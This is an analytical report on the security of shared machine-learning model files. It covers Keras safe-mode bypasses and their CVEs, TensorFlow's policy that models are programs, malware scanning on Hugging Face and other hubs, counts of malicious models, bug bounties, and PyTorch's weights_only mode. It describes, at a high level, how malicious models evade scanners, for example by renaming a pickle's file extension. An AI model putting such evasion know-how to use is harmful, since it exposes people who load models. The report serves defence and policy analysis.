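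| Safe mode ignored for .h5 files | Google's security team: won't fix | Keras fixed it and Google published a CVE |
| Unsafe loading of PyTorch layers | Keras acknowledged the report | Keras fixed it and agreed to a CVE |
| SavedModel loaded in safe mode | Not public | Keras fixed it and huntr assigned a CVE |

Digregorio and colleagues found the fix for the .npz case in Keras's change history. Keras could load weights from .npz, a NumPy format, in a way that allowed pickled code. Someone reported the problem through huntr in February 2024, and the Keras team fixed it in January 2025 without an advisory. A similar report might well have received a CVE a year later, when huntr itself assigned one for the SavedModel flaw, as OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) records.

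Some of this variation is reasonable, since the flaws differ and people learn from earlier reports. But Google's security team and the Keras team disagreed about the same .h5 flaw. If the reporter had stopped after "Won't Fix", Keras would probably have gone on ignoring the safe mode setting, and patching tools would have had nothing to report.

A CVE can prompt other companies to act. Red Hat includes Keras in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI systems, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* rates the July flaw as "Important" for that product. For CVE-2026-1462, OSV's record links to two Red Hat updates. Companies that use such a platform can receive the fix without knowing about Lambda layers.

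The CVEs for old-format files still leave out some versions of Keras. CVE-2024-3660 applies to versions before 2.13, and OSV lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected by CVE-2025-9905. Neither range includes versions 2.13 to 2.15, although CERT/CC had already described them as loading .h5 files without the check. Digregorio and colleagues counted 1.1 million downloads of version 2.15.0 and 900,000 of version 2.13.1 in the three weeks after the release of Keras 3.9.0, more than for any other version except 3.9.0 itself. Patching software that relied on those two CVEs would not have warned users of these versions that safe mode ignored their .h5 files.

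## What model hubs do about untrusted models

In the current policy, TensorFlow's maintainers write that there are "no good ways to detect malicious models" and recommend using a sandbox instead. But many people get their models from hubs, which mainly offer downloads. When its models first appeared on Kaggle, TensorFlow (2023) published an example that needs only two lines of Python. One imports a library, and the other gives it the web address of a model that recognises bird calls. The library downloads the model and loads it into the user's own process.

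TensorFlow's documentation explains that models "can be thought of as programs" and links to the security policy. The policy says that untrusted models should be run in a sandbox, but users have to set one up themselves.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five hubs, including Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, and found that none comprehensively sandboxed the custom code that some models run while loading. Kaggle, which was not in the comparison, comes closer because it lets people run models in online notebooks on its own machines. A malicious model in a notebook can't read the files on the user's laptop, though it may still reach any data the user has put in the notebook. Users lose this protection if they download the model and run it on their own computer.

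### What each hub documents

Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the most popular hubs and classified only Hugging Face as security-oriented. The table combines their findings with those of Siddiq and colleagues.

| Hub | How users get a model | Documented safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Download it, in almost any format | Several scanners, with warnings on the model's page |
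| Kaggle | Download it or attach it to a notebook | No scanning; notebooks run on Kaggle's machines |
| Keras Hub | Load it by name, as a .keras file | No scanning; relies on Keras's own checks |
| PyTorch Hub | Run loading code from a GitHub repository | No scanning; a prompt asks whether to trust the repository |

In July 2024, Hugging Face hosted 752,269 models, Kaggle 5,932 and PyTorch Hub 52, according to *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024). Checking 52 models by hand is feasible, but Hugging Face has to rely on automatic tools.

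According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. If a scan flags a file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. Other tools look for leaked passwords and list the Python functions that a pickle file would import. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan the models. Since October 2025, pages have included results from VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. VirusTotal (2025) says these results will help people judge files before downloading them.

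Hugging Face also gives some organisations a verified badge, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the badge only confirms the organisation's identity and doesn't mean anyone has audited its models. Hugging Face warned in its documentation, as Protect AI quoted it in 2024, that pickle scanning was "not 100% foolproof" and that users were responsible for checking files themselves. TensorFlow's maintainers take much the same position on models.

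Some Hugging Face models need their own Python code, which runs only if the user deliberately sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. However, when Siddiq and colleagues analysed more than 600 online developer discussions, they found that many people thought the option only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. A SavedModel doesn't need the option, because its graph runs without any Python from the model's author.

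Digregorio and colleagues found no security measures at PyTorch Hub, whereas Siddiq and colleagues credited it with a trust prompt and a warning in its documentation that "models are programs". Both descriptions are fair, because the prompt warns users that they are about to run someone else's code but doesn't help them decide whether that code is safe.

Keras Hub depends on the .keras format and therefore on safe mode, which researchers have bypassed repeatedly.

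### Google's two roles

Google, which maintains TensorFlow and owns Kaggle, combined its model site, TensorFlow Hub, with Kaggle in 2023. Google's *TFHub + Kaggle integration* announced that more than 2,300 TensorFlow models were available there, and on 15 November the old site, tfhub.dev, began redirecting to Kaggle. The TensorFlow team told developers they didn't have to change their code, because programs that used the old addresses would automatically download copies from Kaggle. The security policy still gives the old address in its request that researchers demonstrate exploits against Alphabet's models.

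Many of those models came from Google itself or from DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Anyone who runs TensorFlow already trusts Google's code, so a Google model adds little risk if the copy is genuine. That trust does not extend to models from strangers. At the time of the move, people who wanted to publish on Kaggle had to email Google for early access. By 2025, according to Digregorio and colleagues, Kaggle accepted public uploads and did not document any malware or pickle scanning for them.

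Google can defend this combination by arguing that if nobody can reliably detect malicious models, a scanner's approval might make people careless. But in that case Kaggle would be a good place to repeat the policy's advice, since people see a model's page just before they download it. Google also seems to think scanning has some value, since its VirusTotal service now provides scan results to Hugging Face.

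### How scanners treat TensorFlow files

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, sorts threats into numbered classes, which the security company Palo Alto Networks now publishes. Four of them cover SavedModels.

| Class | What the scanner looks for |
|---|---|
| PAIT-TF-200 | A backdoor built into the model's graph |
| PAIT-TF-300 | An op that is not one of TensorFlow's standard ops |
| PAIT-TF-301 | An op that the scanner considers unsafe |
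| PAIT-TF-302 | A standard op that can read any file, such as `ReadFile` |

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* tells users to treat a SavedModel as "packaged code", a phrase close to the policy's wording. It explains that Guardian reports every unknown op under PAIT-TF-300 because an attacker could use one to run malicious code during a prediction.

This warning is sensible, but the attack is fairly unlikely. A SavedModel doesn't include kernels, so an unknown op works only if the victim has installed a library that provides it. An attacker who can get someone to install a library can usually run code without a model. A researcher who invents a harmless new op would get the same warning. The version of the y = 5x model that writes a file uses only standard ops, so this class would not cover it.

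Palo Alto Networks handles standard ops in the last two classes. It rates an unsafe op "Unsafe", but *PAIT TF 302* describes an op that reads files as only "potentially suspicious", because leaking anything with it may require other techniques. The company advises users to avoid SavedModels if possible, and otherwise to tell the model's creator that the model failed the scan. If the model reads a vocabulary file, its creator might not be able to do much to make it pass.

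Guardian's designers accept such false alarms. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the scanner treats the ability to execute arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

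That is about seven issues for each flagged model, and if each model has its own repository, Guardian flagged about 1 in 27. A harmless model with a Lambda layer can add to these totals, so they are not counts of attacks. Protect AI did not publish a figure for confirmed malicious models or for TensorFlow files.

Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code does before deciding whether it is malicious. JFrog says this eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on the hub. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists SavedModel and HDF5 among the formats the scanner covers, and notes that the scanner's results can differ from the label on Hugging Face.

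Covering a format is not the same as detecting attacks in it, and Hugging Face did not detect any of the TensorAbuse attacks.

### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading attacks they had developed against Keras and against Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022, and its developers describe it as secure. The researchers also uploaded ordinary Keras models for comparison, some with harmless Lambda layers. Every malicious file tried to open a command shell, and none was disguised. Information about the attacks had been public for several weeks.

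| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| .keras file that names a Python function (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| .keras file that turns safe mode off | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, either format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
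| No Lambda layer, either format | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Two attacks in Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle with the extension .skops | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Protect AI and JFrog each flagged three of the seven malicious files, and together they flagged five. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from any scanner, so one scanner can catch what another misses. But one scanner's false alarm also becomes the final label. As a result, a Lambda layer that did nothing received the same "Unsafe" label as one that opened a command shell.

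JFrog reported that the harmless layers contained malicious code. Two files are too few to disprove its 96% figure, which concerned the whole hub, but its analysis should get exactly this kind of case right.

The most misleading results were for the two Skops attacks. Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe", although no scanner on the hub supported the format. "Not scanned" would have been accurate. A user might reasonably have trusted the label more than usual, since Hugging Face itself promotes Skops as a secure format.

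Two other tools on the hub, ClamAV and the hub's pickle scanner, found nothing in any of the files. ClamAV is a general malware scanner. Its developer, Cisco, says it can now detect dangerous code in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl, which normally contain pickles. The pickle scanner reported that the malicious pickle was "not a pickle". When the researchers uploaded the same file under other names, the scanner recognised it with the extension .pkl, .pt, .h5 or .onnx, but not with .json, .skops or .keras. An attacker could therefore avoid this scanner by renaming a file, although Protect AI and JFrog still caught it in this case.

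The test included only 11 files and no SavedModels, and the scanners may have improved since. But another company, Trail of Bits, reported a similar result soon afterwards in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025). Its researchers had uploaded a malicious pickle to Hugging Face, and no scanner detected it. Trail of Bits was introducing its own scanner, so it had an interest in showing the weaknesses of the others.

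Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had experience loading or sharing models, and 39 said that using a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. This is reasonable when choosing between a scanned pickle and an unscanned one, but much less so for a format that the scanners don't support.

### Malicious models found on hubs

In one of the first large searches for malicious models, Zhao and colleagues built a tool called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July 2024 they had examined 705,991 models and confirmed 91 as malicious, or about 1 in 7,800. Guardian's rate of about 1 in 27 is almost 300 times as high, mainly because Guardian counts anything that could run code.

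Some of the 91 were experiments by other researchers rather than real attacks. Others were more worrying, including ten models from one user that connected the victim's computer to a remote server and let whoever controlled the server run commands on that computer. The servers appeared to be in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The uploader had labelled the models as being for research, but they did connect to the servers.

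| Format | Models on the hub | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and other pickle-based files | 362,589 | 76 | About 1 in 4,800 |
| Keras | 17,739 | 15 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| TensorFlow | 16,395 | 0 | None confirmed |

Most of the malicious models were pickle files, as expected, since pickle is the most common format on the hub. Keras models were less common but about four times as likely to be malicious, though this ratio is imprecise because only 15 Keras models were malicious and one uploader could add ten. All 15 used Lambda layers, so attackers were already using this method before Keras's developers extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

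The zero for TensorFlow is much weaker evidence than it looks. MalHug found 35 uses of TensorFlow ops that read files, write files or do something similar. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that these ops can't directly run system commands, so they didn't investigate the uses and only marked the models as potentially unsafe. A model that sent the user's private files to a stranger, like one in the TensorAbuse attacks published the following year, would have received the same mark.

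Ali and Case's 2026 scan didn't find a malicious SavedModel either, but it covered few TensorFlow models. The evidence shows only that attacks through SavedModels are rare or going unnoticed.

MalHug also found 72 Lambda layers, and the researchers confirmed 15 models that used one maliciously. If each of those models had one malicious layer, about one in five of the layers was malicious. A scanner that flagged every Lambda layer would therefore raise mostly false alarms, but ignoring its warnings would be risky.

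### Bounties for flaws that TensorFlow declines

TensorFlow's policy doesn't count a new way for a SavedModel to steal files as a vulnerability, but someone who discovers one may still be able to get paid for it. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offers up to $3,000 for a flaw in how a model file works, or $1,500 if the file is a pickle, and accepts reports about every format. The bounty doesn't depend on whether the framework's developers consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

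Huntr's *Exposing Keras Lambda Exploits in TensorFlow Models* encourages researchers to find flaws similar to its example, a malicious Lambda layer in an .h5 file. Google did not consider such a layer a vulnerability in 2024. Huntr presents the example as a starting point, so it would not necessarily pay for another plain Lambda attack.

A reward for a SavedModel attack is possible but less certain. Huntr's *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* names .keras among the most valuable formats but does not mention SavedModel. It favours hidden backdoors, tricks that evade scanners, and attacks that run code when a model loads. A model like those in TensorAbuse carries out its attack only when the user asks for a prediction, but it might qualify by evading scanners.

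The huntr reports on model files mainly improve a scanner. Before Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr in July 2025, Protect AI had used more than 200 of these reports to update Guardian, and the updates applied automatically to the scans on Hugging Face. This helps people who download models from Hugging Face, but it does less for people who receive a model by email or get it from a hub without scanners.

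Huntr does not promise that a report on a model file will lead to a CVE or to publication. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, researchers transfer their rights in a report to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose it to anyone else. The company may share the report but is not required to. A researcher could therefore receive $3,000 for a new attack on SavedModels while TensorFlow's maintainers, other scanner companies and users never hear about it.

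Until 2026, huntr also had a programme for bugs in open-source software, including TensorFlow and Keras. The programme's *Participation Guidelines* allowed huntr's staff to label a report "informative" if a project's maintainers did not respond, and they usually did so for crashes in software that runs locally and for local libraries that load pickle files. Some of the "informative" labels on TensorFlow reports may therefore reflect huntr's rules rather than a decision by TensorFlow's maintainers, which makes them weaker evidence that the maintainers were already rejecting such bugs in early 2023.

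The open-source programme stopped taking new reports on 30 June 2026. Huntr said a major reason was to spare maintainers the work of assessing them. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had already announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports from huntr because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". This may have been partly because more people were using language models to write reports.

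The programme for model files remains open. But the closed programme had led to a CVE for the Keras flaw that let an attacker's SavedModel load in safe mode, and it usually published reports after 90 days. Researchers who want a public record of a similar flaw now have to persuade Google or the Keras team to create one, or find another organisation that can assign a CVE.

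## The objection that the policy shifts the burden onto users

In a 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and hubs address the risks of shared models "partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the user". TensorFlow is a clear example. Its maintainers call isolation on a server shared by several customers "the responsibility of the users to design and implement", and they leave anyone who loads a single untrusted model to find a sandbox themselves.

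Critics object that the policy leaves the work of running models safely to the people least able to do it. A biologist who downloads a model that recognises bird calls has little reason to suspect that it can read files. TensorFlow's maintainers know about the danger and could add a restriction once to protect everyone who installs the next release. Without it, each user has to discover the danger, choose a sandbox and configure it. Users' patching software won't alert them to the danger without a CVE.

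This objection is compatible with the claim that models are programs. Digregorio and colleagues criticise how frameworks present their safeguards, but they too conclude that people must treat shared models as code. The dispute mixes up three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the warning reaches the people who load models, and who could reduce the risk most easily. In 2024, Google told the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) that its documentation covered the problem with Lambda layers. This was a good answer to the first question, but it did not show that users had read the documentation or were the right people to deal with the problem.

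### What users assume about models

In its note on Lambda layers, CERT/CC contrasted TensorFlow's "explicit" security policy with an "implicit" one made up of users' assumptions. Users may assume that a trusted library runs only its own code, whatever model it loads, and that a model only computes a prediction and won't, for example, contact a network.

CERT/CC's researchers had already used this idea in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), which defines a vulnerability as something that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Allen Householder co-wrote both that paper and the 2024 note. Under this definition, developers can't decide what counts as a vulnerability just by writing a policy, because users' expectations count too. TensorFlow's maintainers, by contrast, recognise only problems in scenarios that they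 have described as safe. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) similarly suggests that people who publish models use a security policy to define which problems their project will treat as vulnerabilities.

A Lambda layer violates both assumptions CERT/CC describes, since Keras runs Python code that arrived inside the model file. A SavedModel usually violates only the assumption about predictions. In the version of the y = 5x model that writes note.txt, the code for every op comes from the user's own copy of TensorFlow, but the user still ends up with an unexpected file on disk. Trusting the library therefore gives users little protection, even when they are right that it runs only its own code.

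A security researcher who writes as 5stars217 suggested in 2023 that these attacks surprise people because they think of a model as a pure function, one that does nothing but return a result. The researcher agreed with TensorFlow's maintainers that the behaviour is by design and not a vulnerability, but still saw a need to teach people that model files "aren't just lists of numbers".

An implicit policy is hard to use as a standard because nobody has written it down. Users could expect almost anything, and developers can't promise to meet expectations they haven't heard. CERT/CC offered no data on how many people hold the two assumptions, and it asked framework developers and hubs to align their policies and software with those assumptions only "to the degree possible".

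### CERT/CC's advice to four groups

CERT/CC did not put the whole burden on framework developers. Its note has separate advice for everyone involved in sharing a model.

| Group | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Users | Use models only from trusted sources, check how they behave before deploying them, and treat them like any other third-party software |
| Hubs | Distribute models in the latest safe formats, scan for features that are unsafe to load, and block or flag models that have them |
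| Model creators | Save models in the latest format, avoid features that are unsafe to load, and be careful about building on other people's models |
| Framework developers | Avoid pickle and similar formats; if models must carry code, ban risky language features, allow only a safe subset, or provide a sandbox |

Users would still have a lot to do, some of it difficult. Checking a model's behaviour can easily miss a hidden branch. Limiting downloads to trusted sources works better, but it rules out most of what strangers publish on an open hub. CERT/CC's most practical suggestion is that people who run old versions of Keras in a sandbox should keep anything valuable out of it, which they can do without knowing anything about the model.

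The advice to model creators addresses a problem that users can't solve alone. Each popular model that needs a Lambda layer gives its users a reason to turn safe mode off, and they may stop thinking about it if they do this often. If a creator does the extra work of rewriting the layer with standard parts once, everyone who downloads the model can leave safe mode on.

In its advice to framework developers, CERT/CC gives blocking network access as an example of what a sandbox could do. The advice is about code embedded in models, but the same restriction would help with a SavedModel.

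### What practitioners believe

CERT/CC could only suspect that users misunderstood the risk, but the survey by Digregorio and colleagues provides some evidence. They recruited people through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies, without revealing that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three of them worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields such as data science and robotics.

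Participants rated their comfort with each of four Python scripts that load a shared model, on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort. The two Keras scripts differed only in the safe mode setting. The two PyTorch scripts differed in `weights_only`, an option that makes PyTorch accept little besides numbers, so the user has to get the model's code separately.

| Script | Average comfort | Concerned about arbitrary code execution |
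|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Participants were right to feel more comfortable with safe mode on, since it blocks ordinary Lambda layers. But given how often researchers have bypassed it, far more than eight of the 53 participants (15%) should still have seen a risk of code execution. Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists did, compared with only four of the other 44 participants (9%).

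Of the two unprotected scripts, the Keras one concerned 83% of participants and the PyTorch one only 53%, although a malicious file can run any code in either case. The names may explain much of this difference, because turning off something called "safe" looks dangerous, whereas `weights_only=False` could look like a technical detail. If so, one word in the line that loads a model can alert people who have never read a security policy. The name of the function for loading a SavedModel, `tf.saved_model.load`, contains no such word.

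Digregorio and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than representative. The changes in comfort are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch), but the volunteers may not resemble practitioners in general. Even with a random sample of 53 people, the 15% figure would have a margin of error from about 8% to 27%. Participants named code execution as a reason for discomfort, so someone who thought an attack possible but unlikely may not have mentioned it. The survey had no questions about SavedModels or TensorFlow's policy. It is good evidence that people trust safe mode too much, but it only indirectly supports the claim that they don't know models are programs.

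In a study published in January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub for discussions of `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, the options that let a model's own Python code run. They kept 612 relevant items, of which 519 were bug reports or proposed code changes on GitHub.

Some people thought the option only allowed the library to read metadata, while others confused it with choosing a fixed version of a model. Still others assumed that it worked the same way for every model and framework. Many of those who did worry about security could not tell which of a model's files would run or whether anything would isolate them.

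Other developers understood the danger well enough to refuse to turn the option on, and some copied a model's repository and edited the files so they would not need it. But in many discussions, developers only complained that a model would not load or asked where in their code to put the option. They probably saw it as just a way to get rid of an error message.

The study can't show how common any of these misunderstandings are. Everyone in it had noticed the option, so it leaves out people who load models without realising there is anything to question. The two researchers who selected the items reached only moderate agreement on which were relevant, with a kappa score of 0.50 (0 would be chance and 1 perfect agreement). The discussions are also about Python code, not TensorFlow graphs. However, TensorFlow users may be even less aware of the risk, because they can run a SavedModel without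 setting an option that could alert them to it.

### Python makes no promise, but browsers do

Google's security team and TensorFlow's maintainers have a serious reply to the objection, which is that a general-purpose interpreter can't make a hostile program safe. Nobody expects Python to protect them from a Python script. Python's *Security policy* excludes reports about documented behaviour, such as the ability of `pickle` and `eval` to run code supplied as data. It also excludes bugs that affect only code unlikely to appear in a production program, which is similar to TensorFlow's rule about production-grade models.

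Python's developers once offered a feature, described in Python's *Restricted Execution*, that let a trusted program run untrusted code in a "padded cell" with limited permissions. In January 2003, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, decided to disable it. In an email titled *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, he wrote that the modules had serious security problems and that the developers lacked the resources to fix them. He urged anyone using them as protection against anonymously submitted code to stop immediately.

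Keras's developers, like Python's, tried to contain untrusted code from inside software designed to run any code, and researchers kept finding ways out. Van Rossum responded by removing Python's protection, while Keras's developers kept repairing theirs, although Google's security team would not vouch for it. Python's developers were also more careful about the name, since their documentation expressly preferred "restricted execution" to "safe-Python".

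Web browsers, however, routinely run strangers' programs, and their developers do promise to protect users. *User Agents* (2026), a note by the technical architecture group of W3C, the web's main standards body, lists protection among a browser's duties to its user. Malicious code on a page must not be able to change the user's computer or access data from other sites, and a page should be able to read local files only if the user selects them. Browser developers use sandboxes, memory-safe languages and security teams to achieve this, and have to keep improving their defences as attackers find new methods.

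Browsers can run untrusted code with reasonable safety because code on a web page starts with no general way to read the user's files, and browser companies permanently employ people to keep it that way. TensorFlow's designers gave graphs direct access to files from the start. To offer a browser's guarantee now, the maintainers would have to check more than a thousand functions and remove some that people use. The reply is therefore convincing for TensorFlow as it exists, but it doesn't show that a framework for running models could never offer protection.

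People's expectations differ too. Someone who runs a Python script knows that it is a program. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) asks designers to preserve the expectation that visiting a web page is generally safe, partly because people rely on it when they choose to use a website instead of installing an app. If CERT/CC is right, many people expect a model to be as safe to open as a web page, while TensorFlow gives them only as much protection as Python does.

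W3C's note also covers WebViews, libraries that let apps display web content, which are closer to TensorFlow than a whole browser is. Some apps use a WebView only for their own pages, so WebView libraries don't take on a browser's duties. An app that uses one to visit other people's sites must take on those duties itself. TensorFlow is similar, because many companies run only their own models and would gain little from restrictions on graphs.

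This comparison supports TensorFlow's maintainers, but it doesn't clear Google of responsibility. If the duty falls on the developers of software that fetches strangers' models, it falls partly on the developers of the TensorFlow Hub library, which downloads and loads them. The TensorFlow project publishes that library too, and its maintainers apply the same security policy to all the project's repositories, without distinguishing the engine that runs a graph from the tool that downloads one.

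### Whether a weak protection is worse than a warning

Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues not to rely on safe mode. The survey supports the worry behind this advice, that people may take more risks when a protection looks stronger than it is. Telling users bluntly that models are code doesn't give them false confidence.

A weak protection still stops some attacks, so its overall effect depends on how much users change their behaviour. Suppose a protection blocks a share *b* of malicious models and users respond by loading *k* times as many models from strangers. The number of successful attacks is then multiplied by *k*(1 − *b*). If the protection blocks 80% of malicious models, users are worse off only if they load more than five times as many models from strangers, but if it blocks 20%, the threshold falls to 1.25 times as many.

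Nobody has measured either number for Keras. The survey measured comfort, and people who feel more comfortable don't necessarily download five times as many models. All 15 malicious Keras models that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in 2024 used Lambda layers, so safe mode would probably have stopped most attacks of that period if it had covered every format. The share of attacks it stops will fall if attackers adopt the newer bypasses. On this evidence, safe mode has probably done more good than harm, even though people trust it too much.

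A warning works only on people who see it. Someone who has never opened SECURITY.md keeps whatever assumptions they started with. Chromium's *web platform security guidelines* advise designers to "make the easy thing the safe thing" and to give any unavoidable risky option a name that makes the risk obvious, which puts the warning where developers can't miss it. TensorFlow's maintainers could require an argument such as `allow_model_to_access_files=True` without promising to contain the model.

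A required argument might lose its effect as users get used to it. W3C's design principles warn that people who face too many difficult questions start answering out of habit, and developers who paste `trust_remote_code=True` to fix an error may already be doing this. The argument would therefore work best if most models didn't need it, for example with a loader that accepted purely arithmetic graphs by default.

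### How far limited time excuses the maintainers

Security teams can't investigate every report. Members of Python's team handle reports alongside many other responsibilities, and they may ban people who repeatedly ignore the rules, even if those people's reports have technical merit. Reporters who use language models to look for flaws must check that the functions they describe exist. TensorFlow's maintainers face similar pressure from reports of bugs found by fuzzers.

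Limited time is a weak reason, though, for asking researchers to exploit one of Alphabet's own models. That request saves TensorFlow's maintainers some work but creates much more for researchers. Python's team is also short of time, but it asks only that a bug be exploitable in code that may exist in the real world, and it prefers a short script that reproduces the bug. It still considers reports of crashes that an attacker can cause with input of a reasonable size.

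Other organisations can also share the work, as CERT/CC did with Lambda layers. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* described FLARE-AI, a new system for reporting flaws in AI that can pass reports to CERT/CC. Specialists there review each report and, if it seems justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. If TensorFlow's maintainers decline a report, the researcher may therefore be able to take it elsewhere.

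More CVEs would solve only part of the problem, though. In a summary of the 2021 paper, Spring argues that CVEs could improve communication between researchers who find flaws in machine learning systems and the people who run them. But a CVE is most useful when those people can act on it. In its CVE for Lambda layers, CERT/CC advised them to move to Keras 2.13. A CVE for TensorFlow's ability to run a graph that writes files would apply to every version, with no update to install, so companies would soon learn to ignore it. The complaint about missing CVEs is therefore strong for Keras and for memory errors that the maintainers can fix, but weak for ops that work as intended.

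### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply

The maintainers can also reply that whoever deploys a model knows what is at stake. The maintainers can't tell whether a SavedModel will run on a student's spare laptop or a hospital's server. The hospital knows which records are on its server and whether the model needs an internet connection, so it is better able to limit what the model can access.

However, the hospital may not know what the model can do. Similarly, W3C's design principles say that people often can't answer permission requests well because they lack "crucial context and information". For a SavedModel, TensorFlow's developers have much of that information. They could provide a tool that lists a graph's side effects before it runs. For the altered y = 5x model, the tool would report that the graph writes a file, and a user who expected only multiplication could decide not to run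 it.

Such a list would have gaps at first, because some functions can do more than their names suggest. Users might also trust it too much, as they do with safe mode. But Zhu and colleagues have already made a catalogue of functions, and TensorFlow's maintainers could build on it far more easily than each user could repeat that work.

Doing some of the work centrally can save work overall. For illustration, if a sandbox takes a team two days to set up, and a loader that refuses dangerous ops would take the maintainers 1,000 days to build and test, the loader saves work once more than 500 teams no longer need a sandbox. The true numbers could be less favourable. Nobody knows how many teams run strangers' SavedModels, and some would still need a sandbox because their models use files or because a bug in an arithmetic op might let an attacker get around the loader's restrictions. Google, which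 now only maintains TensorFlow, may also not want to start a project this large.

Getting the warning to users would take much less work. Google could repeat its advice on Kaggle's model pages and beside the two lines of code that download and load a model. This would not limit what a malicious model could do, and some people would ignore the warning. But the biologist looking for a bird-call model would see it before running the code, even without knowing that TensorFlow has a security policy.

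## What other frameworks promise instead

Several projects that load models from untrusted sources do more than warn users. Some restrict what the file can contain, and others require the user's permission before doing anything unusual. The table compares four of these approaches with an ordinary SavedModel.

| Approach | Where the model's computation comes from | Who judges whether it is safe |
|---|---|---|
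| SavedModel | The file, using any installed op | The user |
| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | Code that the user already has | The user, when choosing that code |
| ONNX | The file, using predefined operators | Whoever defines the operators |
| Skops | The file, using approved types | Skops's developers, then the user for any other type |
| Transformers with `trust_remote_code` off | The installed library | The library's developers |

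### Loading only the weights

PyTorch's maintainers start from the same position as TensorFlow's. In the security policy published with version 2.6.0, they write that "Pytorch models are programs", equate running untrusted models with running untrusted code, and link to the same Google pages on sandboxing. They also count a model as untrusted if its training data came from unknown sources.

PyTorch's security policy tells users which ways of loading a model are safer. It recommends distributing a model's weights and its Python code separately. For the weights, it describes safetensors, a format that stores only tensors, as the safest and most restricted choice. It calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` "secure to our knowledge", although this option has a larger attack surface than safetensors. It says that loading an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False` "MUST never be done".

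PyTorch normally saves a checkpoint as a pickle, a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Those instructions can import and call almost any function. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded checkpoints in a restricted mode by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), this mode can't import anything while loading and can call only the functions needed for plain tensors and a few basic types, plus any the user has approved.

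For the y = 5x model, such a file would hold the number 5.0. As with a TensorFlow checkpoint, the user would have to separately get the code that does the multiplication and trust its source.

The new default also stopped some existing files from loading. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, warned users that complete saved models would fail to load, and that files with NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor would require them to approve classes one at a time. The error message explains how to approve a class, but also says that turning the protection off "will likely succeed". PyTorch's documentation recommends turning it off for old checkpoints that contain a complete model.

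Zhou and Song, two engineers at Alibaba Cloud, showed in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) that the mode was less secure than PyTorch's maintainers had believed. Even with `weights_only` on, `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript, a format for saving PyTorch models as programs. They found several flaws in TorchScript and used them to run their own code. PyTorch acknowledged the problem, CVE-2025-32434. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates it critical and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix.

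Read literally, PyTorch's policy would have allowed the maintainers to reject this report, because no topic under "Using Pytorch Securely" counts as a vulnerability and the advice about `weights_only` is in that section. But the maintainers had told people to use the mode for security, and they treated the bypass as a flaw in PyTorch.

In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added the mode's limitations to the documentation and the policy. The mode does not prevent denial of service. The developers try to prevent memory corruption, but it "might still be possible". A file can also contain unexpected values that cause memory errors later in the user's own code.

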